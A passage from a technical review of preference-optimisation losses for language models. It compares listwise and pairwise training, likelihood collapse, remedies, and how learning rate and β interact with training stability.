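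Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the hidden state that is nearly the same at every position in every response. In four collapsed models, this shift alone lowered the scores of good and bad responses by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so the loss did almost nothing to stop it. When they subtracted half of the shift's effect from the collapsed Llama-2 model during generation, the share of degenerate outputs fell from 100% to zero.

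However, the collapse was due more to how Li and colleagues scored responses than to their use of lists. The same kind of loss also caused collapse when they trained on UltraFeedback pairs. Their main loss uses the average log-probability per token, so with β at 0.12 it keeps driving responses apart until the gap reaches about 42 per token. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so with β at 0.1 and responses of 182 tokens, it reaches the equivalent point at a gap of only 0.3 per token.

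DPO models did not collapse even with three times the usual training. The reference model does not seem to explain this, because adding one to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. The Plackett–Luce loss built on the score s sums over tokens, as DPO does, so it should behave more like DPO than like the per-token loss. A controlled test would use that score to train on pairs and on lists, and measure how far the likelihoods of the preferred responses fall, but no such comparison seems to be available.

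Lists did have one advantage in these experiments. On unseen driving lists, models trained on full rankings ordered the three inferior responses correctly in 82% to 92% of comparisons, while models trained on pairs did so in 17% to 27%, well below chance. This difference disappeared on UltraFeedback. There, across 17 Llama-2 runs, models that ranked held-out responses more accurately tended to beat the base model's output less often, as scored by an outside reward model (rank correlation −0.78).

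### Remedies

Removing pairs whose two responses are similar works well where displacement is most harmful. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% had much the same effect. Computing the scores takes one pass through the model, but discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious loss when people supplied the labels. For lists, a developer could instead drop individual responses that closely resemble a better one.

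*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and introduces training examples in order of difficulty, an approach called curriculum learning. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, MixDPO did better than two common changes to the DPO loss. One adds an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred response, and the other, DPO-Positive, penalises the model when that response becomes less probable than under the reference model.

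The fine-tuning term is still a reasonable first choice. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop, although filtering raised the refusal rate further. Li and colleagues judged it inadequate on their driving lists because, after three times the usual training, one rare token still received 71% of the probability taken from the base model's usual tokens. But only 2% of the outputs degenerated, compared with 18% to 24% for DPO-Positive and another remedy.

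Their remedy makes the loss insensitive to the shared shift and penalises the shift's size or its effect on individual tokens, while keeping the fine-tuning term. It prevented collapse in all four base models they tested, and it lowered ranking accuracy by at most two points on the three with a comparable untreated run. But on UltraFeedback, most of the benefit seems to come from the fine-tuning term. Models trained with that term alone beat the base model on 64% of prompts, and adding control of the shift raised this to 65%. A version that controlled the shift without the fine-tuning term beat the base model on only 17%.

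Other losses fix the overall level of the scores directly, for example by using the hyper response of Guo and colleagues. Losses with finite targets, such as InfoNCA and the robust Plackett–Luce loss, instead limit the gaps between scores. Limiting the gaps should reduce the pressure driving probabilities down, but it doesn't stop them all from falling together.

### Gradient size, learning rate and β

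A longer ranking also produces a larger gradient. At the start of training, when all scores are zero, the absolute values of the Plackett–Luce gradients with respect to the scores add up to 1.0 for two responses, 2.3 for four and 6.0 for nine. Wu and colleagues bound the gradient's size by a quantity proportional to the ranking length K, so the number of training steps needed for their convergence guarantee grows with K². Both are worst-case limits for a simplified model, not measurements.

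Dividing the loss by the number of choices, K − 1, removes most of the difference in gradient size between long lists and pairs. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale gradients, though gradient clipping can still affect long lists more than pairs. In online training, GRPO's normalisation serves a similar purpose.

Using lists instead of pairs could also affect gradient variance, the amount by which the update changes from one batch to the next, in two opposite ways. A ranking carries more information than a pair, so each prompt's contribution should be less noisy. But a batch of 128 responses covers 64 prompts if they come in pairs and only 16 if they come in lists of eight, and fewer prompts means more variation between batches. Which effect is larger probably depends on the data. No controlled study appears to have measured this for offline pairwise and listwise losses.

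The learning rate affects when a collapse happens more than whether it happens. When Li and colleagues trained all of Llama-2's parameters, two runs with different learning rates both collapsed once the learning rate summed over all steps reached about 0.00017. From this they predicted that a third run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. Longer training can also damage a model without a collapse. A fine-tuned model trained further with SimPO, using the SimPO authors' recommended settings, beat its starting model on 63% of prompts after the usual amount of training, but on 34% after three times as much.

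Halving β doubles the change in log-probability needed for the same lead in score. This is why a β that is safe for a loss on whole-response scores can fail badly for one on per-token averages. A full ranking needs a wider spread of scores than a pair, so it may also need a higher β, though this is a conjecture. Tang and Feng published a sweep of β, but only for their own top-2 method. To show whether lists are more sensitive than pairs, a study would need to vary β and the learning rate together for both kinds of loss on the same lists.
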